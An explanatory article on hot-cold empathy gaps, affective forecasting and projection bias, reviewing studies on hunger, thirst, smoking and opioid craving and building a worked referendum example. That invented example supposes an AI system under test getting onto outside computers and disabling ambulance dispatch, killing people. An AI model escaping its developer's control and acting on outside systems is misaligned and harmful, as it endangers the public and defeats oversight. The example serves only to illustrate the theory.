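# Hot-cold empathy gaps and affective forecasting errors in choices made in advance

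## Advance choices and the difference between calm and aroused states

People often decide what should happen in situations they are not yet in, as when they write living wills, buy insurance or vote for emergency laws. Psychologists and economists have studied two kinds of error that affect such decisions. The first, the hot-cold empathy gap, is misjudging how much a strong emotion or bodily drive, such as fear, pain or craving, changes what a person thinks, wants and does. The second, affective forecasting error, is mispredicting how one will feel. Both matter when a calm person decides for someone who is frightened or suffering, including their own future self.

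In an invented case, a country holds a referendum when no AI accident is in the news. A clear majority approves a rule requiring all developers to stop their largest training runs, the long computations that produce more capable models, for 90 days if an AI system acts outside its developer's control and harms outsiders. Two years later, a system under test gets onto outside computers and disables the dispatch software of several ambulance services, and people die waiting for help. The rule takes effect that evening.

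The spring vote may not show what the same voters want now, and their views could have moved in either direction. Some may find 90 days absurdly short and want the data centres closed for good. Others may see the halt threatening their jobs while a rival country presses on, and want it lifted within the week. They voted sincerely in the spring, but they were calm then, and the question was about a day when they would not be calm.

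### Choosing now for later

The referendum is an advance choice, a decision made now about what to do if a stated situation arises later. The stated event or finding that puts the choice into effect is its trigger. The referendum's trigger has two parts, loss of control and harm to outsiders.

A precommitment is an advance choice that someone has made hard to reverse, so that it binds whoever chooses later. Whether the 90-day rule is a precommitment depends on how hard it is to suspend. If parliament can suspend it by a simple majority on the night of the accident, the voters have done little more than record an opinion. But if suspending it requires a second referendum, which takes four months to organise, they have bound themselves for the whole halt.

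Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, follow the organisation theorist James March in saying that all decisions involve predictions of future tastes or feelings. Someone ordering lunch has to predict only a few minutes ahead, whereas the spring voters had to predict how they would feel two years later, in circumstances none of them had lived through. The easiest way to make such a prediction, according to Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in *Predicting Hunger*, is to start from what one wants today and adjust for the changes one expects. This method works perfectly as long as tastes stay the same.

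Governments rely on such predictions too. Loewenstein and Schkade point to Oregon's experiment in rationing health care according to public values, and to similar efforts in transport safety and environmental policy. In the surveys behind these policies, people typically predict how they would feel if their health or environment were different. If these predictions are systematically wrong, a policy that follows them will be wrong too, and the 90-day referendum has the same weakness.

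A later change of preference does not by itself prove that an advance choice was a mistake, because the person may have expected the change. When healthy people refuse in advance a treatment that sick people tend to accept, they may have failed to foresee what they will want. Loewenstein and Schkade think this is part of the explanation, but they also allow that healthy people may know their preferences will change and want to impose their present ones anyway. Similarly, a voter who supports the 90-day rule because they expect to panic has not made a forecasting error.

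### Hot states and visceral factors

A hot state is one of strong emotion or bodily drive, such as fear, pain, craving or anger. A cold state is one in which a particular emotion or drive is weak or absent. A person can be in both at once. For example, a voter with a severe toothache is in a hot state with respect to pain but may be in a cold state with respect to fear of AI. A person in a cold state is not necessarily wise or well informed.

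The distinction comes mostly from George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted to explain why people knowingly act against their own interest. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) attributed this to what he called visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug craving. He defined a visceral factor as something that directly affects how a person feels, usually for the worse, and changes how desirable different goods and actions are relative to one another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

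Fear meets both conditions because it is unpleasant and makes getting away more attractive. It can still look out of place on this list, since people tend to think of fear as a response to information and of hunger as something the body does by itself. Pain also meets both conditions, as does anger, which is typically unpleasant and increases the appetite for aggression. Fear also resembles the bodily drives in how its effects change as it grows stronger. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, but a very sleepy one may fall asleep at the wheel without ever deciding to. Similarly, mild fear leads to reasonable precautions, and extreme fear to panic or paralysis. Fear can also conflict with belief, as it does in people with phobias, who typically know that the thing they dread is harmless but fear it anyway.

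Loewenstein describes several ways in which strong visceral factors also narrow attention. A very hungry person will give up almost anything else for food and becomes short-sighted about it, though probably no more impatient than usual about money. People who are hungry, in pain, angry or craving a drug also tend to become selfish. If public fear of AI worked like this, frightened voters would overvalue whatever promised immediate safety and give too little weight to next year's costs and the people who bear them. This is an extrapolation, because many of Loewenstein's examples concern people in acute bodily need, while most voters would only read about the ambulance failures.

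Loewenstein grants that a theory could treat visceral factors such as fear as changes in taste, but thinks this would hide real differences. People can easily tell whether they would rather be in pain, but whether they would be better off with other tastes is an abstract philosophical question. Visceral factors rise and fall quickly with outside circumstances and leave no lasting change in a person's dispositions, whereas tastes change slowly through experience and reflection, and the change lasts. Visceral factors also depend on chemical regulation in the brain, while tastes depend on stored information about what is worth having.

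His notation keeps them apart as well. The total value U of a plan that extends over time is

U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, αₜ₁, …, αₜₘ, t)

where the x's are the things a person consumes at time t, the α's are the levels of the visceral factors at that time, and the function u turns both into value. Tastes belong to the function. A rise in one of the α's can therefore make an option far more attractive while the person's tastes stay exactly as they were. In these terms, a citizen who comes to distrust AI companies over two years of dealing with them has undergone a change in u, and it will probably last. A citizen who wants every data centre closed on the night of the accident may have undergone only a change in α, and could want something else a month later.

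Hot-cold empathy gaps can both help and hinder precommitment, which Loewenstein illustrates with an alarm clock. In the evening people readily place the clock across the room, because the next morning's misery hardly seems real to them. Their indifference to how they will feel in a future hot state makes it easier to limit what they can do in it. But people also underestimate how strongly that state will affect their behaviour, and someone who does not expect to switch off the alarm and go back to sleep sees no reason to move the clock.

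Both tendencies could affect the referendum. Calm voters might be too quick to restrict what they can do when frightened. Or they might leave the 90-day rule easy to repeal because they cannot imagine wanting to repeal it. The theory does not establish which tendency is stronger, and Loewenstein calls his claims propositions to stress that they are tentative.

### Feeling, preferring and doing

Suppose one of the voters, a nurse, voted for the rule. In the spring she expected that after an accident she would be terrified for months, want a 90-day halt, and campaign to keep it if anyone tried to lift it. When the accident comes, she is badly shaken for four days and wants a halt of several years. After that she is mostly busy. Then a petition to cancel the halt goes round her ward, and she signs it against her own judgment because everyone else is signing.

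She has mispredicted her feelings, her preference and her behaviour, and she could have made any one of these errors without the others. Psychologists use the term "affective forecasting" for predicting how one will feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, distinguish it from predicting outside events, such as the price of a share, and from predicting one's own behaviour, such as whether one will divorce.

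In economics, *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes a related distinction between "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a decision, and "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. The nurse's wish for a long halt reflects decision utility, and her four bad days reflect experienced utility.

People can also act against their own preferences. Loewenstein distinguishes the "desired value" of an action, the value a person regards as being in his or her own interest, from its "actual value", the value implied by what the person does. The two differ greatly for an addict during a craving. The nurse's signature is a similar case, though the pressure on her came from her colleagues.

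An error about feelings is strong evidence of an error in choosing if Wilson and Gilbert are right that many questions about future events and behaviour are really questions about future happiness. On this view, people want to know whether they will marry because they think marriage will decide how happy they are. That is plausible for marriages and careers but less so for a referendum. The nurse may want the halt for the sake of strangers, and may go on wanting it even if it makes her own life worse. Evidence that people misjudge their future happiness is therefore weaker evidence that they misjudge their future votes. Studies of preferences and choices are needed to show that.

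People also change their minds because they learn something. Suppose investigators discover, within a week of the accident, that the system escaped through a flaw present in every model already in use, so stopping new training runs would not reduce the immediate danger. A voter might now oppose the halt because of this information, which the wording of the rule did not allow for, without being frightened or having misjudged herself in the spring. Loewenstein's formula does not account for this kind of change, because he assumes that the person already knows the values of x, α and t when choosing.

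In practice, the same news tends to bring both fear and information. Sales of earthquake insurance rise after an earthquake, when, according to Loewenstein, anxiety is at its peak but the objective risk is, if anything, probably at a low point. The usual explanation is that a recent disaster comes easily to mind, so people overestimate the chance of another. Loewenstein suggests that the anxiety itself may cause part of the increase. Buyers would behave the same way under either explanation. A surge of support for a longer halt would be just as ambiguous, which is a serious difficulty for anyone deciding whether the new preference should override the old one.

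### Where the research came from

Adam Smith described much of this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He saw behaviour as a struggle between the passions and an "impartial spectator", the outsider's view that people can take of their own conduct. Ashraf, Camerer and Loewenstein (2005) point out in *Adam Smith, Behavioral Economist* that his passions included hunger and sexual desire along with fear, anger and pain, which is close to the grouping Loewenstein later made. From the spectator's view, a pleasure a year away matters as much as one available now, whereas people moved by the passions care mostly about the present. Smith also thought that some situations would overwhelm anyone's self-command.

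Smith also noticed that people mispredict their future feelings. In his example, a man who has lost a leg expects to suffer for the rest of his life with a wooden one, but soon finds that he can enjoy all the ordinary pleasures of company and solitude. Ashraf and colleagues read this as an early statement that people underestimate how well they adapt. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith as Behavioral Economist?* questions the connection between Smith and behavioral economics, and his notion of happiness is one of the points in dispute.

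In another passage, Smith wrote that while we are at ease, we cannot sense what our brother suffers on the rack and can only imagine ourselves in his place. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) opens with these lines. It argues that strong emotion changes people so much that a calm person trying to predict how they would be when aroused faces much the same problem as someone trying to understand a stranger.

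One strand of the modern research began with behavioural economists studying choices that standard theory explained badly. A common account of impulsive behaviour held that people give disproportionate weight to whatever is immediately available. Loewenstein objected that this could not explain why hunger, lust and anger so often lead to impulsive acts while many other immediate temptations do not. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) later turned part of his answer into a formal model. Its central claim is that people "exaggerate the degree to which their future tastes will resemble their current tastes".

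Social psychologists started by studying how people predict their own happiness. Wilson and Gilbert observed that until recently almost all research on prediction had dealt with external events or people's own behaviour, and had neglected whether people know what will make them happy, by how much and for how long. The most common error in affective forecasting research is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong a future feeling will be or how long it will last.

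The economists find that people underrate the force of emotion, while the psychologists find that people overrate it. Differences in measurement may explain some of this disagreement. Loewenstein and Schkade noticed that people in several pain studies expected more pain than they later reported, while at least two studies found the opposite. Those two measured what people chose to do rather than how they rated their feelings. Both findings can also be true of the same person. The nurse expected months of terror and had four bad days, but during those days she wanted a far longer halt than the one she had voted for.

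## The hot-cold empathy gap

The nurse showed a hot-cold empathy gap in the spring, when she knew that an accident would frighten her but did not foresee how long a halt the fear would make her want. Van Boven and colleagues point out that predicting a reaction to an emotional situation involves working out which emotion it will arouse and how that emotion will affect the person. The gap is a mistake about how the emotion will affect attitudes, preferences and behaviour. Researchers often cannot tell this mistake from one about which emotion will arise, because they measure only the final choice or judgment.

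### The forms of the gap

The nurse made a cold-to-hot error, in which a calm person underestimates the effect of a future hot state. This form has by far the most evidence. Van Boven and colleagues cite studies of hunger, nicotine and opioid craving, embarrassment and sexual arousal, among others. For instance, men who are not aroused think they are less likely to be sexually aggressive than aroused men think they are.

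In a hot-to-cold error, an aroused person overestimates how long a current preference will last. The nurse made this error if she assumed on the night of the accident that a month later she would still want a halt of several years. A country that wrote its halting rule in the week after an accident could make the same error. Van Boven and colleagues know of relatively few demonstrations. For example, hungry people may expect chocolate cake to tempt them even after a large meal, and owners of an object overestimate what they would pay for it if they did not own it. They suspect that researchers have concentrated on calm people's errors because these bear more directly on addiction and other problems that arise in the heat of the moment. If so, the shortage of studies is poor evidence that the hot-to-cold error is rare.

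*Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (Fisher and Rangel, 2013) measured both errors on the same scale, the amount of money people bid for snacks. Participants bid while either hungry or full, knowing that they would eat some of the snacks when hungry and others when full. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. In a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run “Hot” and “Cold”*, Fisher and Rangel conclude that both gaps deserve equal attention in public policy. An experiment on snacks is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it is a good reason not to assume that only calm people misjudge themselves.

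The gap can also be retrospective. A year after the accident, the nurse may forget how frightened she was and conclude from her demand for a halt lasting several years that she is an excitable person. The main evidence for retrospective gaps comes from a few experiments by the psychologist Loran Nordgren and colleagues. The gap is interpersonal when people misjudge how a hot state affects somebody else, as when a calm minister wonders why the public is so upset. Experimenters have found interpersonal gaps for thirst, cold, embarrassment and ownership, so this form is better documented than the retrospective and hot-to-cold ones.

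### What emotion changes

Van Boven and colleagues attribute the gap to the way emotions change the mind. They borrow an evolutionary account in which each emotion works like a program that prepares mind and body for a situation our ancestors met repeatedly. Fear, for example, directs attention and memory towards threats and changes adrenalin levels and digestion. They single out four effects of emotion that a calm person would have to imagine.

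Emotion narrows attention, as Loewenstein described, and frightening things in particular capture and hold it. It is difficult, and may be impossible, to imagine noticing different things from those one notices now. Attention also changes the hot state itself. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments in which people put their fingers in ice-cold water, and those who attended to the sensation typically found it less unpleasant than those who tried to distract themselves. To predict how bad a pain will feel, people would therefore have to guess what they will attend to during it.

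Emotion also makes things seem closer. Events that arouse strong feeling seem nearer in time, and threatening objects look physically nearer than harmless ones. An accident on the other side of the country might feel as close to a frightened voter as one down the road.

Emotion's effect on interpretation is probably the hardest to notice. People who have listened to depressing music see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces, and people in a sad mood find smiles less genuine. Emotion also makes outcomes that match it seem more likely. A frightened voter may therefore sincerely estimate a higher chance of another accident, and see this as a judgment about AI systems rather than a symptom of fear. This makes it even harder to tell new information from new emotion after a disaster.

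Finally, different emotions bring different urges to act. Anger makes people surer of their conclusions and readier to act, usually against whoever angered them. Fear prepares them to escape, and sorrow makes them passive. So "hot" preferences can depend on which emotion people feel. An angry public might want to punish the developer, while a frightened one might care more about shutting the machines down.

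According to Van Boven and colleagues, people have little or no introspective access to these processes. They see a smile as false or a danger as near without noticing that their mood contributed to the perception. This would explain why they cannot foresee the change when calm. It would also explain hot-to-cold errors, since even people who are feeling an emotion may not see how much their outlook depends on it.

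Much of the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The studies of music, faces and threatening objects show that emotion has these effects, but their link to the empathy gap is inferred. Fisher and Rangel came closer to observing the process when they found that hunger distorted people's bids through their estimate of how tasty a food would be, but not through its healthiness.

Bad memory is another possible cause. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* (2008), a press release about a study of smokers, attributes the gap partly to people forgetting how intense their past cravings were. But forgetting over months or years cannot fully explain the gap, because people also misjudge states they were in minutes earlier. In an experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, participants copied out a mildly amusing joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times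 found it less funny, and also expected it to be less funny to people hearing it for the first time. The same happened with shocking pictures and with the noise of vacuum cleaners. Repetition had dulled the participants' reactions, and they failed to allow for this when predicting how others would react. Someone who reads accident reports for a living might misjudge the public's reaction to an accident in the same way.

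### Judging others by oneself

Van Boven and colleagues propose a "dual judgment model" of interpersonal gaps. To predict how another person will react to an emotional situation, people first predict how they themselves would react, then adjust for any differences they see between themselves and the other person. Under this model, someone who mispredicts their own reaction will also mispredict the other person's, even if they know exactly how similar the two of them are. Another possible explanation is that people just fail to notice that others are different. Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how similar others are to themselves. In the 1930s, for example, researchers found that students who admitted to cheating in exams thought cheating was more common than other students did.

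To test whether people begin with themselves, Van Boven and Loewenstein had students read about three hikers in Alaska who went without food for several days because of a bear. When asked to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. The students attended a university famous for its outdoor life, so they may have found it easy to imagine being the hikers. A later study therefore used experiences that some participants could never have. In it, 139 undergraduates read about either Tom, who had testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died at birth. They rated how far they had mentally traded places with that person on a scale from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women averaged +1.27 for Tom, and men averaged +0.98 for Sheila.

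About half of the students (52%) also thought of something similar in their own lives, such as a serious flu or an unfair grade. But feeling that one has shared an experience does not guarantee insight. In a study by Hodges and colleagues, women who had just given birth felt more concern for other new mothers, and more understanding of them, than pregnant women without children did, but they were no better at working out what those mothers were thinking.

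These reports of trading places are slightly awkward evidence because they come from introspection, which is unreliable according to the same theory. Van Boven and Loewenstein ran an experiment at a campus gym that did not depend on such reports. They offered people a bottle of water for completing a short survey, and randomly assigned them to take it just before or just after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Participants said whether thirst or hunger would be more unpleasant for the hikers, and whether it would be worse to have left the water or the food behind. They also answered both questions for themselves in the same position.

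| Share of participants who expected | Before exercise | After exercise |
|---|---|---|
| thirst to bother the hikers more than hunger | 57% | 88% |
| thirst to bother themselves more than hunger | 61% | 92% |
| the hikers to regret the missing water more | 52% | 82% |
| themselves to regret the missing water more | 61% | 88% |

People were randomly assigned to answer before or after a workout, so the two groups should have been much alike, and the hikers they imagined were equally lost. The answers of about 60% and about 90% cannot both be right, so at least one group was wrong. People who had just exercised may have exaggerated thirst, and those on their way in may have underrated it. Determining which group was wrong would require comparing their answers with what people do or feel in the situation, and nobody observed any real hikers.

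The gym survey also offered some support for the model. Van Boven and colleagues reasoned that if people corrected for everything at once, their own thirst would be directly related to their answers about the hikers. Instead, thirst and warmth were correlated with people's predictions about themselves, which in turn predicted their answers about the hikers. Once the analysis included the self-predictions, nothing else helped explain the answers about the hikers. But people gave both sets of answers in the same survey, and correlations cannot prove which judgment they formed first.

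Studies that vary who the other person is provide better evidence. O'Brien and Ellsworth, whose abstract Bownds (2012) reprints in *We don't project our visceral states*, found that people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. In both studies the effect disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Van Boven and colleagues give a more detailed account of the winter study, in which the other person was a student campaigner lost on a hike, described as either a left-wing Democrat or a right-wing Republican. Being cold did not change participants' predictions for a campaigner from the other side.

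That fits a model in which people use themselves as a guide only to those who seem similar. But it does not mean that they judge their opponents more accurately. A shivering person has a fairly good idea of what a lost hiker is going through, and in this case ignored it because the two disagreed about politics, which has no bearing on how cold someone gets.

### Predictions against later choices

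*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that compared smokers' predictions with what later happened. The 98 participants all smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (Yong, 2008). The "hot" group went without cigarettes for 12 hours before the first session, then held a lit one without smoking it. The "cold" group smoked until the session began and held a roll of tape. Both groups were then asked about a second session, when they would hold a lit cigarette after 12 hours without smoking. They predicted the smallest sum that would persuade them to wait another five minutes before smoking at that session. A comparison group attended only the second session.

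At the second session, when all the smokers were craving cigarettes, they could change their price. Nearly half of the cold group asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of the hot group, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The cold group's prices rose significantly overall, while Yong reports that the hot group's fell slightly.

In this design, the price people set while craving is the standard for judging their earlier predictions. The cold group had set their prices too low, although as regular smokers they must have known cravings well. A quarter of the hot group also raised their price, so some of the increases in the cold group probably had nothing to do with an empathy gap. People may have just wanted a little more money.

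Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes an eight-week study of only 13 people with heroin addiction who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they chose just before a regular dose, while craving, and $35 when they chose just after one. They would receive the extra dose in the same circumstances either way, so their state when they chose probably accounts for the difference.

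As in the gym study, this difference alone does not show which price was mistaken. The researchers also had the patients choose between cash and an extra dose on the spot. When craving, they valued the immediate dose at $75, which suggests that $60 was more accurate than $35. But people tend to pay more for anything they can have immediately, so the $75 is an imperfect standard.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen studied a much milder drive. They had people choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or not. People's appetite on the day of choosing also had a significant effect on their choices, although only their appetite on the day of eating was relevant. Van Boven and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people who had just had a large meal overestimated how well they would resist temptation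 once they were hungry again.

A broken intention is not enough to demonstrate an empathy gap, so it was important that Read and van Leeuwen compared people with different appetites. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a Dutch study in which about half of the participants said they would take an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a molasses waffle. When the snacks arrived a week later, 27% switched to the candy bar or the waffle. They might have underestimated their future hunger, but they might also have given the healthy answer because it sounded better, or found a waffle harder to refuse once it was in front of them.

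### Pain in retrospect

In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld tested how people judge a hot state they have already been through, which would seem easier than judging an unfamiliar one. In one experiment, which Van Boven and colleagues describe, participants took a memory test while exposed to painfully cold water, which lowered their performance. Later they judged how much the pain and their own characteristics had each affected their results. Some made this judgment while again exposed to the ice water, and the others made it free of pain.

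Participants who were free of pain underestimated how much it had lowered their performance. According to Van Boven and colleagues, only those in pain again judged its influence accurately. A claim about accuracy is stronger than a claim that the groups differed, because it requires measuring how much the cold water had actually lowered people's scores. The result also means that people misjudged a hot state even when they had recently experienced it.

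Nordgren and colleagues found the same pattern with fatigue and other drives, and when participants judged another person's behaviour. Telling people to correct for their current state did not help. Blaming a drive rather than their own character also left people more satisfied with their poor performance. In a later study by the same researchers, people who were not hungry judged impulsive eating more harshly than hungry people did. Calm investigators could likewise judge decisions made during an emergency unfairly, by mistaking the effects of fear for incompetence.

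### How firm the effect is

As of 2026, there is good evidence that people's current hunger or craving distorts their predictions for other times, but much weaker evidence about the size of the distortion. Most of the samples are small. The opioid study had 13 patients, and the 98 smokers were split into three groups. Small studies can easily overestimate an effect, especially if journals prefer striking results.

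The clearest negative finding concerns thirst. Kramer and colleagues had fed pretzels to 33 adults and then asked whether they would prefer pretzels or water the next day, and 21% chose pretzels. Among 32 other adults, who were asked after a lecture and had not eaten anything salty first, 66% chose pretzels. Thirst seemed to have distorted the first group's choices, but the groups were small, they were tested in different settings, and participants were not randomly assigned to them.

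Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I'll have water tomorrow*, repeated the test with 198 students in one laboratory, randomly assigning some to eat pretzels before choosing. Of those who ate them, 20% chose pretzels for the next day, compared with 21% of those who did not. A sample that large would almost certainly have revealed a medium-sized effect. The researchers also questioned 63 people in a lecture, and only 32% chose pretzels. That was about half the share in Kramer and colleagues' comparison group, which had apparently included an unusually large number of people who liked pretzels.

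Mazachowsky and colleagues call their result a partial replication, because students who felt thirstier were more likely to choose water whether or not they had eaten pretzels. This is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, since people who like water may both report more thirst and choose water for the next day. On the other hand, about 80% of the students who had eaten nothing salty already preferred water, which left little room for thirst to raise the figure. The students were also choosing for an imaginary break, so a wrong choice had no consequences. The experiment seriously weakens one demonstration of the gap, but it does less damage to the studies in which people made real choices about cigarettes or buprenorphine.

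Other researchers, including O'Brien and Ellsworth, have had more success with thirst when participants judged someone else. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) found that people projected their thirst onto others more when they were very thirsty and had not been able to drink. Both teams changed the original procedure and added new conditions, so their results support the general idea but don't show whether an exact repeat of the gym survey would produce the same figures.

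Another objection is that some apparent empathy gaps may be present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) followed 397 American smokers for 12 weeks and used saliva tests to check what they reported. The smokers overestimated how often they would abstain by nearly 40 percentage points. The paper estimates that they gave later benefits about 67% of the weight they gave immediate ones, but believed that in future they would give them 85%. Smokers who underestimate their present bias in this way will be too optimistic about quitting even if they predict their cravings correctly.

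This objection mostly does not apply to the cigarette experiment. Both main groups set a price for a future delay and could change it later, with the cigarette in hand. Present bias should have raised both groups' prices, but only the cold group's rose overall. The objection also does not apply to the $60 and $35 valuations, because both were for a dose five days away.

Chaloupka and colleagues also looked for an empathy gap over months instead of hours. They gave some of the smokers, chosen at random, extra encouragement to abstain during the second month. Beforehand, the smokers expected this to have no lasting effect, as one would expect of addicted people who cannot imagine being less addicted. Afterwards, they were more likely to abstain but had become more pessimistic about abstaining. Simply projecting present feelings onto the future does not explain this result.

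One difficulty is deciding which state counts. Chaloupka and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the passing craving or the long-term addiction matters more when people decide to quit. A smoker who has just put out a cigarette is in a cold state with respect to craving, but is still addicted. A voter who feels calm one afternoon during an anxious year is just as hard to classify.

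## Projection bias: the error written as a formula

Economists can use the projection bias model of Loewenstein and colleagues to work out how the empathy gap affects shopping, saving and other decisions. In the model, people predict their future preferences as a mixture of the ones they will really have and the ones they have today. They foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. For example, someone who has just eaten knows that hunger will make chocolate more tempting but underestimates the difference.

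### The formula

Suppose that someone now in state s′ is trying to predict how much she will value something in a later state s. Her prediction is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what she will consume. Loewenstein and colleagues use "consumption" for any experience that affects well-being, including illness and noise, so c could be life under a halt on AI training. Her state is whatever shapes her tastes at the time, such as hunger, addiction or fear. The function u gives the true value of c in a given state, so u(c, s) is the value c will have for her when the time comes, and u(c, s′) is the value it would have if she stayed as she is now. The tilde on ũ marks a prediction, and the vertical bar means "as seen from".

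The remaining symbol, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the bias. (In Loewenstein's earlier formula, the α's stood for levels of visceral factors, which s represents here.) If α = 0, the second term disappears and she predicts her future tastes correctly. If α = 1, the first term disappears and she assumes she will want exactly what she wants now.

The snack choices that Read and van Leeuwen collected from office workers fit this pattern. Of the workers who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Of those who were full and expected to be full, 26% did. The figure was 42% for hungry workers who expected to be full and 56% for full workers who expected to be hungry. If the first two figures reflect people's true preferences, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, workers who expected their hunger to change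 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. If we treat these percentages as utilities, which is only a rough guide, α is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

Economists call the interpersonal gap "interpersonal projection bias". In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one offered $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both errors correspond to an α of about 0.45. In a related experiment, people buying on others' behalf were asked to explain the owners' high prices, and they blamed greed rather than attachment to the mug.

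Beyond the example of mugs, Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, cites an experiment by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch that found interpersonal projection bias in choices about effort.

### The price of a halt

Suppose the spring ballot had asked voters how much of their income they would give up for an emergency halt. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A citizen would accept a cost of 2% of her income when calm and 10% when frightened after an accident. If α = 0.5, the calm citizen predicts that when frightened she will accept

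0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

She therefore votes against an automatic halt that would cost her 8%. After the accident she would gladly pay 8%, but the rule does not exist. In the spring she had tripled her figure to allow for her future fear, and she may have thought this was generous.

The error also runs the other way. Suppose she votes a week after the accident, while still frightened, on inspections that will continue for years after she has calmed down. Once calm, she will accept a cost of only 2%, but she now predicts that she will accept 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. She therefore agrees to inspections costing 5%, and then spends years paying more than twice what she thinks they are worth.

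| α | Calm citizen's prediction of what she will accept when frightened | Frightened citizen's prediction of what she will accept when calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |

With these figures, the calm citizen wrongly rejects the 8% halt if α is above 0.25, and the frightened citizen wrongly accepts the 5% inspections if α is above 0.375. "Wrongly" here means only that the choice goes against what she will want at the time. This doesn't settle whether anyone should act on her frightened 10%.

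The formula mixes utilities, and shares of income are not utilities. Mixing the percentages instead requires an assumption like the one Loewenstein and colleagues make about purchases. They treat an item's value as separate from the value of everything else, and its price as the value of the other things the buyer gives up. For the halt, this means assuming that fear changes how much the citizen values a halt but not how much she values her income, and that each percentage point of income is worth the same to her.

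Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. If fear also halved the value she placed on money, the calm citizen would predict about 4.7% instead of 6%. If the sacrifice grew with the square of the percentage, so that each extra point hurt more than the last, she would predict about 7.2%. Either way, she would still reject the 8% halt.

A more important limit is that the model takes the change in tastes as given. Some voters might fear unemployment more than AI, and accept a cost of 10% when calm but only 2% once the layoffs begin. With α = 0.5, they would also predict 6%, and might commit in the spring to a halt they will later resent. The formula alone therefore cannot show whether commitments made when calm will be too weak or too strong, because that depends on what people turn out to fear.

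### Choices that are hard to undo

Loewenstein and colleagues apply the model to durable goods such as tents. Suppose a tent lasts D days, its average value to the buyer is m̄ a day, its value on the day of purchase is m₁, and its price is P. The tent is really worth D·m̄ − P to her, but she perceives

D·m̄ + αD(m₁ − m̄) − P

The middle term is her mistake, which is positive on days when camping appeals to her more than usual and negative when it appeals less. Suppose a $230 tent will last 100 days and be worth an average of $2 a day, so that buying it would lose her $30. If her α is 0.5 and she is shopping on a sunny afternoon when the tent seems worth $3 a day, she expects to gain $20 and buys it.

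A shopper with projection bias who has only one chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most shoppers have many chances. They can pass up a good tent today and buy it next week, but if they buy a bad one, they usually have to keep it. Over time, projection bias therefore leads people to buy too much. Cooling-off laws, which let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days, reduce this asymmetry. They may also discourage salespeople from stirring up short-lived enthusiasm.

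Legislation could work similarly. If parliament can pass a permanent halt on any day but finds it very hard to repeal one, a single day of intense fear may produce a law that most people do not want the rest of the time. Likewise, a single day of impatience could end a halt that most people usually support if repeal is easy and reinstatement is hard. This stretches a model of shopping a long way, but it suggests that one day's mood matters most when a decision can be made on any day and is hardly ever reversed.

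Kaufmann uses the formula to study work, which becomes more unpleasant as people get tired. In one example, a student called Anna has α = 0.5 and gains 3 units of benefit from every hour of study. The unpleasantness of studying, measured in the same units per hour, equals the number of hours she has already studied, so she should stop after three. While rested, she underestimates how tired she will get and plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans on four in total, and after three she stops. Both plans were too long, but she studied for the right amount of time because she was free to change them.

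If Anna had committed in the morning to six hours, 18 units of unpleasantness would have cancelled out her 18 units of benefit. By stopping after three hours, she comes out 4.5 units ahead. The commitment would therefore have made her worse off, even though she would have been fresh and calm when she made it.

People who are free to change their plans can still waste effort. Kaufmann also describes Alice, whose college application will take six hours and bring her 18 units of unpleasantness and 12 units of benefit. With α = 0.5 and no fatigue yet, she expects only 9 units of unpleasantness, so she starts. Some people in this position give up halfway and get no benefit, although they still do better than if they had committed to finishing.

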